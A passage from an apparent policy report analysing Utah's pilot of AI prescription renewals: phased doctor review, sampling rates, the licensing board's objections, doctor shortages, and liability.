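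The published results come from phase one, in which doctors check the AI's work, and the pilot was still in that phase seven months after its launch. The results show how often the doctors agreed with the AI, but not what happens to patients once the doctors stop checking.

How well phase three works also depends on volume. At the pilot's average of about 257 requests a month, a 5–10% sample would contain at most 13 to 26 renewals. If 1% of renewals were wrong, the sample would include a wrong one about once every four to eight months. At the same sampling and error rates, a service with 20,000 renewals a month would have 10 to 20 wrong ones in its sample each month. A fixed minimum number of checks would protect patients of a small service better than a percentage.

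Doctors would still look at roughly a third of requests, so the system would save them less time than "autonomous" suggests. Out of 100 requests, they would handle the 28 that the AI refers and check 4 to 7 of the 72 it approves. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save more time, but might also let through cases that doctors would have questioned.

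### Patient safety and access to care

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared, or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

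The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, which is meant to save doctors' time, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review addressed the immediate danger, but the board's main objection concerns what happens after phase one. It was also unclear who on the state's side had the medical knowledge to judge the results. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists oversaw the pilot and that none was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board and an advisory group that includes clinicians, and it has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

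The case for the pilot starts with the shortage of doctors. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that some counties have none. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. If the law requires a doctor to approve every renewal and none is available, some patients will run out of medicine. Doctronic also argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI should be compared with a doctor's hurried approval, and its questions may be more thorough.

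This argument is strong in principle, but the pilot has not yet tested it. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits. A shortage of reviewers does not limit the pilot now. Doctronic's proposal mentions more than 100 doctors in Utah, so 257 requests a month would be fewer than three each. Cost would matter more as the service grows. At an assumed $120 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time would use up the whole $4 fee.

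Removing the advance check helps patients overall if:

share who would otherwise go without × harm of going without > share of renewals that doctors would rightly have stopped × harm of a wrong renewal

Suppose doctors would rightly stop 3% of the AI's renewals, but requiring their approval would leave 6% of patients without medicine. Removing the check is then better unless a wrong renewal does more than twice as much harm as a missed one. If requiring approval would leave only 1% of patients without medicine, removing the check is worse unless a missed renewal does more than three times as much harm as a wrong one. Utah has a rough idea of how many renewals doctors would rightly stop, based on how often its doctors disagreed with the AI, but it has no published figure for how many patients would go without medicine if approval were required.

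The answer probably differs between medicines. Apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, can cause serious bleeding in the wrong patient, but a patient who runs out may have a stroke. Wrongly supplying or withholding an allergy tablet usually does little harm. A state short of doctors could drop advance checks for allergy tablets early and keep them for blood thinners, provided patients can get a doctor's decision quickly.

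Responsibility for the renewals is harder to settle. The state says that a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal, either because the doctor approved it or because doctors wrote the protocol the AI followed. In phase three, most renewals will carry the name of a doctor who never saw them. That resembles nominal review, although the state discloses it, requires insurance or self-insurance for AI errors, and leaves patients free to sue. Pharmacists, whom Doctronic's own proposal describes as overburdened, become the last people to see each renewal before the patient.

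The first term of the agreement ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available. By then Utah had also allowed an AI app to issue new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app, from Nolla Health, began doing so on 5 October for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, and then checks at least 10% a month. This time the company met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.
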